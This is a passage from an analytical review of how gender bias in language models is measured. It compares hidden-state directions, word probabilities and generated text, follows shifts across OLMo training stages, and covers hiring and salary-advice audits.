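Removing part of a hidden state could also reduce bias simply by damaging the model. Making an equally large change in a random direction is one way to check. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) did this with Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, using pictures in which the person's gender was unclear. Removing a gender direction at one middle layer reduced the number of "female" answers for four occupations, and adding a female direction produced more of them. A random change of the same size had neither effect. The model and task are different, but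 the result makes damage a less likely explanation for the drop in Llama's polarization.

Removing the gender direction gives stronger evidence about how a stereotype reaches the text than about where the model stores it. The direction comes from contrasts between female and male inputs in general, so it probably helps the model track anyone's gender, including that of a person described as someone's mother. A model could store the association between nurses and women elsewhere and still need this direction to produce "she".

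### Debiased text with the associations still in place

Bouchouchi and colleagues then fine-tuned the models to reduce gender bias. Llama's bias score for electrician moved from -0.90 to -0.17, and polarization fell in all three models, but least in Mistral. The models' scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following hardly changed.

Neutral texts count towards the total in the bias score, so the improvement for electricians doesn't necessarily mean the model wrote about more women. Ten male texts, 50 neutral ones and no female ones would also give a score of -0.17. Bouchouchi and colleagues found that the fine-tuned models wrote more neutral texts overall, which is appropriate for an assistant that shouldn't assume a gender.

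Fine-tuning changed the hidden states much less than it changed the generated text. The gap between female-leaning and male-leaning professions narrowed slightly, but the latent polarization stayed above what random directions would produce. The latent scores after fine-tuning also correlated with the bias in the original model's text about as well as the original latent scores had. Prompting could bring back the associations that fine-tuning had suppressed.

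These remaining associations are not necessarily a fault. A model has to represent the fact that most nurses are women to answer correctly when asked about it, and deleting that fact would make the model less accurate. The associations matter if they affect the model's text in situations that the fine-tuning didn't cover.

Bouchouchi and colleagues tested this on English exercises and bedtime stories, two tasks adapted from Lum and colleagues. Fine-tuning reduced Llama's polarization from 0.28 to 0.08 on the exercises but did not reduce it in the stories. Removing the gender direction from the original model, by contrast, lowered the bias in both tasks.

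Their sample texts suggest one reason for the difference. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote an exercise about a librarian, a woman called Emily. After fine-tuning, its exercise described what librarians do in general and used "they". An exercise can avoid gender like this, but a bedtime story usually needs a main character. The fine-tuned model's sample story was about a nurse named Emma who "lived for her work". If this pattern is typical, the model learned to avoid describing individuals more than it learned to vary their gender.

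After fine-tuning, the correlation between latent scores and bias in the text fell substantially in the exercises but stayed high in the stories. A developer who tested only the exercises would have thought the problem was largely solved. The hidden states were therefore a useful warning that bias could return in another task, but they didn't make it possible to predict which one.

### From hidden states to word probabilities

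The latent score is a representation measure, so a high correlation with generated text doesn't show that the probability of "she" after "nurse" would predict the text equally well. At a model's last layer, however, the two are directly related. The model computes the score of each token as a dot product between the final hidden state $h$ and a stored vector $u$ for that token. With the softmax formula at temperature 1, this gives:

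$$\log\frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})}=(u_{\text{she}}-u_{\text{he}})\cdot h$$

The log ratio measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction from "he" to "she". A gender direction estimated from other contrasts may differ from this one, and the model further transforms hidden states from earlier layers before it computes the probabilities. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how closely a latent score follows the probabilities.

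Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, gave eight chat and instruction-tuned models sentences about people and asked which gender each sentence indicated. For each prompt, they measured the hidden state's position along a gender direction and the probability that the next token was a female word minus the probability that it was a male word. The correlations between the two measures ranged from 0.69 to 0.96 when they found the direction by the usual method of averaging differences, and from 0.85 to 0.98 when they used a new method that gives more weight to prompts with a larger probability gap.

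These correlations are probably higher than they would be for neutral sentences about jobs. Cyberey and colleagues replaced explicitly gendered words with neutral ones in only half of their data. In much of the other half, a word such as "she" revealed the gender, so the internal and external measures could easily agree. The prompt also included a direct question about gender, unlike a neutral sentence such as "My friend is a nurse."

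Removing the gender direction reduced the typical probability gap in all eight models, but by very different amounts. With the new method, the gap fell from 0.65 to 0.02 in Mistral-Nemo-12B but only from 0.65 to 0.32 in Llama-3.1-8B. In both models, the direction had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities, so even a very high correlation does not mean that the direction accounts for all of the bias.

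Cyberey and colleagues also tested the direction on a different task, choosing a pronoun for sentences such as one about a surgeon reassuring a patient. In the small model Qwen-1.8B, the correlation between the hidden states and the pronoun probabilities was still 0.82, but most sentences lay on the female side of the direction, including many for which the model preferred "he". To reduce the bias effectively, the researchers had to move the zero point, using the average hidden state from a third of the test sentences. Anyone using a latent score to estimate how many women a model will write about would likewise have to calibrate it against text the model has generated.

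An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) found a weaker relationship between hidden states and task performance in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*. They removed the names and pronouns from biographies in Bias in Bios, inserted each of 470 first names, and asked four models for the person's occupation. Each model received about 3.6 million prompts, covering 28 occupations.

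Each occupation has two coefficients. One shows whether the model identified the job correctly more often when the name was more feminine. For Llama-3.1-8B, this was 0.68 for dietitian and -0.55 for pastor, meaning that with more feminine names the model was correct more often for dietitians and less often for pastors. The other, internal coefficient shows whether the model gave the correct job a higher probability when the name lay further towards the female side in its hidden states. Across the 28 occupations, the rank correlation between the two coefficients was 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.76 for Mistral-7B.

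Those are moderate to strong correlations, but the internal coefficient missed some biased occupations, including nurse, and wrongly flagged others, such as physician. Both coefficients came from the same prompts, so differences in prompts can't explain these errors. The false alarms may arise because An and colleagues took the most probable job as the model's answer. If a feminine name lowers the probability of "physician" from 90% to 70%, the internal measure detects a change, but the answer stays the same.

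Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026), in *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, compared embeddings with outputs for seven categories of stereotypes about women and found that the strength of the connection also depends on the model. The correlation was 0.55 in the chat version of Llama-2 and 0.39, just short of significance, in BERT. The base version of Llama-2 gave inconsistent results. The two correlations are not strictly comparable because BERT predicted a hidden word, while the Llama models generated a longer continuation.

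### Next-word probabilities and answers after the same sentence

In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) compared a probability measure with a generation measure, without using hidden states. They collected 124 things with gender stereotypes, including occupations, shops, sports and school subjects. For each, they wrote "direct" sentences, in which a person is involved with it ("Someone works as a nurse"), and "indirect" sentences, in which it is only mentioned ("Someone mentioned a friend working as a nurse"). Matching control sentences replaced the stereotyped word with a general term.

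For the probability measure, they ran a model on the sentence alone and added up the probabilities of "she" and "female" as the next word, and of "he" and "male". They then calculated how far the log ratio moved compared with the control sentence:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{P(F\mid\text{sentence})}{P(M\mid\text{sentence})}-\log\frac{P(F\mid\text{control})}{P(M\mid\text{control})}$$

They reversed the sign for male stereotypes, so a positive average always means a shift towards the stereotype. Subtracting the control removes a model's general preference for "he" or "she", much as Kurita and colleagues' correction does.

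For the generation measure, they added either "The gender of the person is likely" or a question with the same meaning to the same sentence. They collected ten responses per prompt at temperature 1 and classified them with lists of gendered words. The score is the increase over the control in the percentage of responses that match the stereotype.

| | Probability measure | Generation measure |
|---|---|---|
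| Text before the measurement | The sentence alone | The sentence and a request for the person's gender |
| Models | Four base models | The same four, their instruction-tuned versions and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Unit | Change in log ratio | Change in percentage of responses |
| Indirect shift as a share of the direct shift | 81% | 73% |

On the probability measure, direct sentences produced an average shift of 0.81, which multiplies the odds of the stereotyped gender by about 2.2. Indirect sentences produced an average shift of 0.66, which multiplies the odds by about 1.9. In the indirect condition, 119 of the 124 items moved the probabilities in the stereotypical direction. The generated responses moved the same way, with indirect mentions of stereotypically female things raising the share of female responses from 14.2% to 34.8%.

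Both measures therefore show that a stereotyped word shifts a model towards one gender, and does so nearly as strongly when the word has little to do with the person. The difference between 81% and 73% is hard to interpret because the percentages cover different models and use different units. If a gender starts at 50%, log-ratio shifts of 0.81 and 0.66 add 19 and 16 percentage points, so the indirect shift is 83% of the direct one. If it starts at 10%, the same shifts add 10 and 7.7 points, so the indirect shift is 77% of the direct one. The change of units alone could account for much of the gap.

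This agreement is between averages, and Chen, West and Gonen did not correlate the two measures item by item, so their results don't show whether the occupations with the largest shifts in probability also had the largest shifts in the responses. The responses also answered an explicit question about gender, and the model may behave differently when it writes a story in which gender comes up in passing.

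The probability shifts are also uneven, which the averages hide. For direct sentences in Llama-3.2-3B, female stereotypes moved the log ratio 1.27 towards women, while male stereotypes moved it only 0.24 towards men. This difference is weak evidence that the model has much stronger stereotypes about women, because gender-neutral items such as swimming also moved the log ratio 0.48 towards women. The shifts are almost equal, at 0.79 and 0.72, when measured from those items instead of the control sentences. In Qwen2.5-7B, the neutral items hardly moved the log ratio, so the same adjustment leaves most of the imbalance.

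The indirect sentences raise a problem for tests of occupational bias in general. If "she" becomes more likely after someone merely mentions a friend who is a nurse, a high probability of "she" near "nurse" may come partly from the occupation word itself rather than from the model treating the nurse as a woman. Generation measures can separate these two causes only if they identify whom each pronoun refers to.

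Chen, West and Gonen could not use the probability measure on the instruction-tuned models. After a complete sentence, these models assigned almost no probability to the gendered words, probably because their chat format made a marker for the next part of the conversation more likely. Generated responses were still easy to collect, but the study could not compare the two measures for the assistants that most people use.

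## How training stages change the two measures

An assistant starts out as a base model, so researchers can test the same model before and after post-training to see whether its early associations survive. Chen and colleagues suspected that post-training explained the many women in chat models' stories, but they based this on comparing GPT-4o with the much older GPT-2 XL. The OLMo models allow a cleaner comparison because their developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training.

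### From the training data to the finished model

Thaler and colleagues traced the gender associations of 220 occupations from Dolma, the text used to train the first OLMo 7B, to the text the model generated. They sampled 100,000 documents per occupation and counted the male and female words in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male words. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

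They then generated over three million texts, 50 for each combination of occupation, prompt, decoding setting and model version. Their main score, the average distance between women's share and 50%, runs from 0 to 0.5 and is half the neutrality score that Lum and colleagues use.

| | Average distance from parity | Equivalent split | Average change in women's share, compared with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
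| Training data | 0.25 | 75/25 | |
| Base model | 0.35 | 85/15 | -8.5 points |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.21 | 71/29 | +10.5 points |
| After preference training | 0.25 | 75/25 | +27.1 points |

The training data and the final model have the same score, but the data under-represent women in most occupations and the final model over-represents them. The score doesn't show this change because it ignores direction. Post-training produced a bias towards women in many occupations, but the fall in the score from 0.35 to 0.25 alone would suggest that it had removed part of a bias towards men.

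The shift was very uneven. The table estimates women's share in four sectors from the distances and changes that Thaler and colleagues report.

| Sector | Training data | Base model | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners | 41% | 28% | 78% |
| Life and social science | 26% | 21% | 78% |
| Computing and mathematics | 18% | 12% | 65% |
| Construction | 13% | 6% | 23% |

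Construction still had the lowest share of women, but scientists caught up with healthcare practitioners, whose share had been 15 points higher in the data. The correlation between women's share in the data and in the generated text was strong for the base model, but only moderate to low for the two later versions. The most male jobs therefore kept their rank better than those in the middle.

Part of the change may come from the prompts, because the base model's prompts differed from those used for the two later versions. Those two versions shared the same prompts, and women's share still rose by about 17 points between them, so preference training evidently had an effect too.

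Decoding settings and prompt type (neutral, positive or negative) explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share within each model. They could still have noticeably changed the average, because most of the variation probably comes from differences between occupations. If the shares have a standard deviation of 25 points, a setting that applies to half the texts and explains 3% of the variance could move women's share by nearly 9 points.

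### A further rise at each stage in OLMo 3

Gadhia and colleagues tested a newer model, OLMo 3 7B, at four stages: as a base model, and after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. They asked it to write narratives of up to 300 words, each about a worker in one of 15 occupations, with or without a university education. In the gender-assumed setting, the model had to fill in missing details such as the person's name and gender. This produced 9,600 narratives at four temperatures.

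The prompts differed less between stages than those for the first OLMo. The base model received almost the same task description as the later versions, followed by the start of a narrative, such as "The nurse is".

The odds of a female character rose after each stage. The last two columns convert the odds ratios into percentages for occupations in which the base model wrote about women 50% or 10% of the time.

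| Stage | Odds compared with the base model | 95% confidence interval | 50% becomes | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% | 20% |
| Preference training | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% | 26% |

Most of the increase came with supervised fine-tuning. The evidence for further increases in the later stages is weaker because the three intervals overlap heavily.

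The OLMo 3 base model already leaned towards women, so this was a rise in women's share and not a reversal. For nearly all of the 84 occupations that Gadhia and colleagues considered for the study, the base model wrote about women more often than would be expected from US labour statistics. The first OLMo's base model leaned towards men, but the two models differed in both training data and prompts, so it is unclear which explains the contrast.

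Occupation affected a character's gender much more than training stage did. Compared with artists, the odds of a female character were 8.21 times as high for secretaries, 0.14 times as high for programmers and 0.006 times as high for carpenters. If the base model wrote about women in half its narratives about artists, women would make up 89% of its secretaries and 0.6% of its carpenters. After all three training stages, these shares would be 96% and about 2%.

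These odds ratios can't show whether the order of occupations changed, because the regression behind them multiplies the odds for every occupation by the same amount at each stage, which keeps the order fixed. The separate rates for each stage are better evidence, and in them the male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have female characters. Gadhia and colleagues also didn't pick the 15 occupations at random, but chose them partly based on the base model's results for them in early tests.

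Errors in classifying gender are unlikely to explain the rise. The classifier was 90.5% accurate on narratives with a stated gender, and it would have to be wrong far more often than that on the later versions' texts to make a constant share of 50% look like 76%. Counting pronouns would have worked less well, since 15.9% of the narratives with a stated gender were in the first person and contained no gendered pronouns.

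After post-training, the model wrote about more women but still described women and men differently. When the prompt stated the gender, supervised fine-tuning increased the variety of content in narratives about men by 0.99 standard deviations. The increase for women was 0.27, and it was not significant after the two later stages. The base model's narratives about women had been slightly more varied than those about men, so post-training reversed this difference. Post-training also made the narratives less positive in tone, with a larger change for men than for women.

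### Searching the post-training data for a cause

Gadhia and colleagues looked for an explanation in OLMo 3's fine-tuning data, which contains about 2.1 million requests and answers. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male ones, and most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men. If the model had copied these proportions, it should not have become so much more likely to write about women.

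In the check on occupations, however, the researchers used the text of the user's request to label the gender associated with each mention, but supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model to reproduce the answers, which may have a different gender balance. The audit also didn't cover the preference data used in the next stage.

For the first OLMo, Thaler and colleagues examined the preference data, which pairs an accepted answer with a rejected one. Training makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Both kinds of answer contained more male words than female ones, with an average imbalance of 12.8% in accepted answers and 20.4% in rejected ones. Because the imbalance is smaller in the accepted answers, training on these pairs can still push a model towards women. This could plausibly explain the rise after preference training, but testing it would require retraining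 the model on pairs without that difference.

The data from the preceding stage could explain the first rise more simply. In the fine-tuning examples for the first OLMo, 39% of the gendered words near occupations were female, a more even balance than in Dolma. That balance could explain a move towards parity, but not a strong tilt towards women.

A general preference for women among raters could also be a cause. Some developers train a reward model to score answers as human raters would, and use its scores in post-training. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested 16 reward models on Winogender sentences. Six favoured the male versions, four favoured the female versions, and six had no clear preference. Adding an explicit instruction changed between 9% and 32% of the decisions, so these preferences partly depend on the prompt. The models showed no shared preference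 for women, although they might score whole stories differently from single sentences.

The effect of a training stage can also depend on the stages before it. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* (2024) compared how versions of Llama and Pythia wrote about people who disclosed that they were transgender or non-binary. Supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training increased bias in most models, while preference training alone typically reduced it. Results for one stage may therefore not hold when developers combine the stages differently.

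A similar shift towards women appears when models assess job candidates. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, compared ten base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The base models slightly favoured female candidates over otherwise identical male ones, and post-training increased this advantage by 396%. It also increased the weight the models gave to qualifications by 235% to 352%. The base models had given little weight to any of the candidates' details, so much of the increase in the gender effect may come from the tuned models giving more weight to everything in the profile.

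Wang and colleagues also examined 110,295 safety examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and found that 5.8% mentioned gender. Some of the examples argue for equal standing between groups. Such examples could make a model more likely to choose a woman even if they contain few female words next to job titles, and word counts would then miss them. This is untested, because nobody has trained the model without these examples.

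### Probability measures before and after post-training

The studies of OLMo's narratives measured generated text at every training stage, but not the probabilities of gendered words. Other researchers have tracked probability measures through training and found much smaller changes.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of OLMo 2 at stages from early pre-training to the finished assistant, using StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs. The smallest model's preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in about the first 7% of pre-training. It then stayed roughly level through post-training, with small shifts for some kinds of stereotype.

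Before any training, the smallest model preferred the stereotyped sentence in 56.9% of the 320 gender pairs in CrowS-Pairs, and after 13,000 steps it did so in 62.8%. An untrained model has no stereotypes, so the first figure must come from chance or from differences between the sentences, such as their wording. The early rise should therefore be measured from 56.9% rather than 50%, which makes it about 6 points.

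Yahia and colleagues also tested whether these preferences follow the training data. For each sentence, they measured how often the word for the group and the stereotyped word appeared near each other, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(u,v)=\log_2\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

Here $P(u,v)$ is the probability of words $u$ and $v$ appearing close together, and $P(u)$ and $P(v)$ are their separate probabilities. A value of 2 means they appear together four times as often as they would by chance. The researchers subtracted the value for the anti-stereotyped word from the value for the stereotyped one and correlated the result with the model's preferences, controlling for word frequency and sentence length. There was no correlation at the start of training, but it became significant after about 2,000 steps and largely remained after post-training.

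Post-training strengthened stereotypes about professions in two models and weakened them in a third. The difference in log probability between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Qwen2.5, but fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The internal representations behind these preferences changed little, as in the experiments by Bouchouchi and colleagues. *Aligning to What?* (2025) similarly found that preference training barely changed how Llama 3 and Mistral associate a dialect with negative traits.

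*Bias after Prompting* comes closest to testing how instruction tuning affects the order of occupations by bias. It used WinoBias sentences that each mention two jobs and took the job with the higher probability as the model's choice. An occupation's score was the difference between how often the model chose it with a male pronoun and with a female one. Across 40 occupations, the scores of the base and instruction-tuned versions had a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B. The average size of the bias was smaller in the instruction-tuned versions, falling from 40.9% to 34.1% in Mistral and from 30.9% to 29.5% in Falcon.

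The researchers also asked the base models to pick the right job in a multiple-choice question and write the answer. Bias in the written answers correlated with the scores from probabilities at 0.98 for Mistral and 0.96 for Falcon, although the average bias was lower in the written answers. Probabilities therefore predicted which occupations would show bias in a task that used the same sentences. But when the researchers began the prompt for Llama 3 8B with statements that reversed common stereotypes, such as one that all drummers are women, the correlation became -0.62.

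The tests behind these stable results are poorly suited to detecting the shift towards women in OLMo's narratives, so the two findings are compatible. In WinoBias, the sentence already contains "he" or "she", and the model chooses between two jobs. If a model becomes more likely to write "she" for every occupation, its choice between a physician and a secretary need not change. In the Bayes' rule equation given earlier, WinoBias measures only the link between job and gender, not the general preference for "she" or "he". Many StereoSet sentences have the same limitation because they also start from the group.

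OccuGender does include the general preference, and its Gemma-2-9B results, given earlier, compare the base and instruction-tuned versions. On implicit questions, the ratio of female to male probability went from about 2:1 in the base version to 8:1 in the tuned version for female-dominated jobs, and from about 1:43 to 1:7 for male-dominated jobs. Both groups shifted towards women, though the ratio remained far higher for female-dominated jobs. On explicit questions, male-dominated jobs moved further towards men. The tilt towards women can therefore appear in an assistant's probabilities too, at least in one model and with some prompts.

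### Predicting the assistant from its base model

The findings suggest that a base model's probabilities may predict much of the order of occupations by gender in an assistant's text, but not the text's overall tilt toward one gender. This is an inference, because neither Thaler and colleagues nor Gadhia and colleagues measured next-word gender probabilities. The prediction about order is stronger for the extremes, such as carpenters and secretaries, than for the middle of the list, where the first OLMo's ranking changed considerably.

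If the inference is right, the two kinds of measure disagree partly because they test a model at different stages of training. In the first OLMo, women made up about 12% of people in computing and mathematics in the base model's text, but about 65% after preference training. Because preference training had changed the model, a developer who relied on the base model's text would have been as wrong about the assistant's gender skew as one who relied on the base model's probabilities.

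It is less certain how this affects the choice between models. If post-training raised the odds of a female character by the same factor in every model, the models would rank the same on skew but might rank differently on neutrality. The factor probably varies because developers use different data and methods, and two OLMo models are too few to estimate how much.

Measuring both quantities at every stage is difficult. Word probabilities can be uninformative after post-training, as Chen, West and Gonen found with instruction-tuned models. Generated answers can be uninformative early in training. Yahia and colleagues found that OLMo 2 often favoured a particular answer letter in multiple-choice questions, which could bring its bias score close to zero regardless of the associations it had learned. A better test would give every checkpoint the same story opening, measure the probabilities where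 the first gendered word appears, and compare them with the gender of the characters in the finished stories.

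## Whether associations predict hiring decisions and advice

Most of the tests described so far measure which gender a model associates with a job. When an employer uses a model to rate CVs, or an applicant asks it what salary to request, the concern is whether its answer changes with the person's gender, which the prompt may state or a name may suggest. Using a bias score to warn of such differences assumes that a model that associates engineering with men will also rate women's engineering CVs lower.

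The assumption can fail. A CV gives a model much more to go on than a job title, and post-training may have taught it to favour women in general, as Wang and colleagues' hiring comparison suggests. A simple equation separates a general preference from the effect of an association:

$$g(o)=a+b\,s(o)$$

Here $g(o)$ is how many more points a CV for occupation $o$ receives under a woman's name than under a man's. The association $s(o)$ is the share of women minus the share of men in the model's stories about that job. $a$ is the general preference for women, and $b$ is how strongly the association affects the rating. In this invented example, $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 1.

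| Job | Association | Extra points for a woman's CV |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Teacher | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Engineer | -0.8 | 1.2 |

The associations correctly predict how the jobs rank by gender bias in hiring, but they predict the wrong direction of bias for engineers. This model writes mostly about male engineers, yet it favors the woman's CV.

Suppose the same model must assign a woman and a man with equal qualifications to one nursing job and one engineering job. The woman's advantage is larger in nursing, so the model gives her that job. The general preference cancels out because she gets one of the jobs either way. This test can detect the effect of the association but not the general preference. A test of CVs for a single job measures only the sum of the two. To separate them, researchers need CVs for several jobs and association scores from the same model.

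### Word associations and decisions in the same models

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested both associations and decisions in eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and chat versions of Llama-2. For the associations, they adapted the Implicit Association Test. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two names or labels, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each word. The score is:

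$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(f,X_f)}{N(f,X_f)+N(f,X_m)}+\frac{N(m,X_m)}{N(m,X_f)+N(m,X_m)}-1$$

$N(f,X_f)$ is the number of stereotypically female words that the model pairs with the female name, and the other terms are defined the same way. In one response about school subjects, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 - 1, or 0.43, on a scale from -1 to 1. The test uses words the model has written, so it measures bias in generated text and provides no direct evidence about next-word probabilities.

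In the decision test, the model wrote short profiles of two people and then gave each a role. For example, it suggested which member of a married couple, Julia or Ben, should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. For other prompts, it suggested who should take a science class and who should lead a project. The score is the share of stereotyped decisions, and 50% is neutral.

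On average, the models favoured the stereotype in both tests. The mean association scores across the eight models were 0.36 for career and family, 0.30 for science and humanities, and 0.26 for power. Individual models differed widely, with a career score of 0.95 for Claude 3 Opus and almost zero for two of the Llama-2 models. Scores also varied with the wording of the prompt. The largest Llama-2 model scored 0.04, 0.38 and 0.65 on career with three different versions.

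To measure the link between associations and decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do an association task and a decision task in the same prompt. Their supplement also reports how well a WEAT-style score from one of OpenAI's embedding models correlated with those decisions.

| Predictor | Correlation with decisions, by response | Correlation with decisions, by stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Word association test | 0.35 | 0.65 |
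| Embedding score | 0.19 | 0.47 |

The word test was the better predictor across individual responses. Across the 21 stereotypes, the difference between 0.65 and 0.47 could be due to chance.

Bai and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression to 617 responses. Each one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68. The regression predicted that GPT-4 would make a stereotyped decision 61% of the time even when the association score was zero, meaning neutral, and 81% of the time when it was 1.

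These results are weaker evidence about gender and jobs than they first appear. The analysis pools 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and only three of them compare men with women. Some of the correlation could come from GPT-4 having stronger stereotypes on some topics than on others, which would not help predict how it treats women in different jobs.

Combining the tasks in one prompt may also have strengthened the link. When GPT-4 suggested who should lead the wedding workshop, its context already contained its own list pairing "wedding" with Julia or Ben. Staying consistent with that list would produce a correlation even if the associations had no effect on decisions made separately. The two tests also use the same names and topics, and Bai and colleagues describe the correlation as mainly "a sanity check". As with Katô and Miyao's matched word lists, a correlation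 between such closely matched tests shows that a link can exist but probably overstates its strength for other tasks.

GPT-4's internal vectors are not public, so the embedding scores came from a separate model, which makes the comparison with embeddings uneven. Bai and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on Llama-3-8B, whose vectors they could read. In 133 usable responses, the word test again predicted decisions, and a score from the model's last layer did not. But the last layer may have been a poor choice, because its scores correlated with the word test at only 0.30 across stereotypes, compared with 0.73 for a layer in the middle of the model.

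Bai and colleagues did not report a correlation between association and decision scores across the eight models. The two Claude 3 models made the most biased decisions and had two of the three highest association scores, while Alpaca-7B and the smallest Llama-2 model scored low on both. However, association scores tended to rise with model size and decision scores did not. Small models could also have scored low partly because they had trouble following the instructions.

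### Judging one person at a time

GPT-4 made fewer stereotyped decisions when Bai and colleagues asked about one person instead of two. They told GPT-4 that a person was interested in a class, workshop or role, and asked whether it would suggest that person, yes or no. The table gives its answers from 0 (always no) to 1 (always yes).

| Class, workshop or role | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Science class | 0.91 | 0.18 |
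| Humanities class | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Career workshop | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Home workshop | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Leader | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Supporter | 1.00 | 0.94 |

GPT-4 linked science with men in the word test, with a score of 0.68, yet it recommended the science class to women far more often than to men. The stereotype was still present, as GPT-4 recommended women slightly more often for humanities than for science, and men slightly more often for science than for humanities. As in the invented CV example, a general preference for women outweighed the association. But in the workplace scenarios, men had the advantage for the career workshop and the leading role.

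A model could therefore show a different bias when a company uses it to score applications separately than when a company asks it to divide roles among its staff. A word association test might predict bias in dividing roles better than bias in scoring applications.

### Knowledge questions, grading and salary advice

Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, ran three tests on four models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o Mini, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 2.5 Plus. They first told the model it was, for example, female or Hispanic, and gave it multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. Next, they told the model that the user was male or female and asked whether the user's answer to a question was correct. Finally, a user described in a similar way asked what salary to request for a junior or senior job in Denver in one of five fields.

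| Test | Whose identity varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | The model's | 5 of 720 comparisons significant, 2 after correction for multiple tests |
| Grading answers | The user's | Where the difference was significant, the model accepted women's answers more often |
| Salary advice | The user's | 111 of 400 comparisons significant |

Both the direction and the amount of bias varied between tasks. In grading, the models sometimes favoured women even when the women's answers were wrong. In salary advice, they often told women to ask for substantially less than men. The benchmark results showed almost no bias, so neither they nor the grading results would have led a developer to expect the bias against women in salary advice.

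The counts of significant results do not measure how much larger one bias is than another. Each benchmark comparison used 100 questions, so a persona that changed two or three answers could not have produced a significant difference. The researchers collected 30 salary answers per persona and job. If those answers are nearly identical, even a small gap in dollars can be significant.

Only 40 of the 400 salary comparisons are between men and women, because each model and job has one such comparison, six between ethnic groups and three between kinds of migrant. The total of 111 significant comparisons does not show how many of those 40 were significant.

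Sorokovikova and colleagues deliberately did not examine which professions the models associate with men or women. Their results show that one kind of bias test can fail to predict another in the same model, but they don't show whether gender associations would have predicted the salary gaps. Salary advice may also depend on what a model has learned about pay. A model could associate a field equally with both genders and still suggest lower salaries to women because women in its training data earned less.

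### The same CV under different names

In a correspondence experiment, researchers send out applications that differ only in details that suggest the applicant's gender or race, such as the name. The method comes from studies of human employers and works equally well on models. If the qualifications are identical, a difference in the average rating must come from those details.

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications for teaching jobs at a Texas school district. They made eight versions of each of 801 applications, one for every combination of two genders and four racial groups. They then gave eight models the CV and interview transcript from each version and asked for a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5. Across models, women received moderately higher ratings than men. In tests on GPT-3.5, this pattern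 persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interviews, or told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance.

Many people associate teaching with women, so the preference for women could be a stereotype, a general preference or both. In the earlier equation, the experiment measures $a+b\,s(o)$ for only one value of $s(o)$. In the published version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), Gaebler and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the disparities, but a stereotype about teachers would also predict the gender result.

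A difference in ratings may or may not affect who gets hired, depending on the cut-off. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the original applications, women received the top rating of 5 more often than men, although the estimate was imprecise. If a rating of 4 was enough, men and women passed at nearly the same rate. Removing names and pronouns had little effect on these pass rates. The rest of an application can reveal gender, so a model that ignores names may still treat men and women differently.

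*Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, a 2024 preprint, used a similar method, giving CVs randomised names and having GPT score them from 0 to 100. The later published study covered several models. According to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), it found that CVs with comparable qualifications scored higher with women's names and lower with Black men's names. A single average for all men would hide the lower scores for Black men.

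JobFair, a benchmark of gender bias in hiring, also uses real CVs with identifying details removed. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that the bias stayed much the same when researchers changed the content of the CVs. This suggests that the models were responding to gender itself and not just using it to infer missing information about a candidate's qualifications.

A large effect size in such audits doesn't always mean a large difference in scores. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) found some values of Cohen's d above 2, which would normally be very large, but warns that nearly identical ratings can inflate them. Suppose a model gives half the men's CVs 80 points out of 100 and half 81, and half the women's CVs 81 and half 82. The averages differ by one point, but Cohen's d is 2 because the ratings within each group hardly vary. The one-point difference could still decide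 who is shortlisted if many candidates have similar scores.

### Audits across jobs and generations of models

A preference for women is common in these audits but not universal. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* cites a study by Rozado that found this preference in nearly all of 22 models tested on 70 professions. The paper suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in job descriptions. Audits of the same model can also conflict. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2025) describes two CV audits of one version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive gender and racial bias, and the other found neither.

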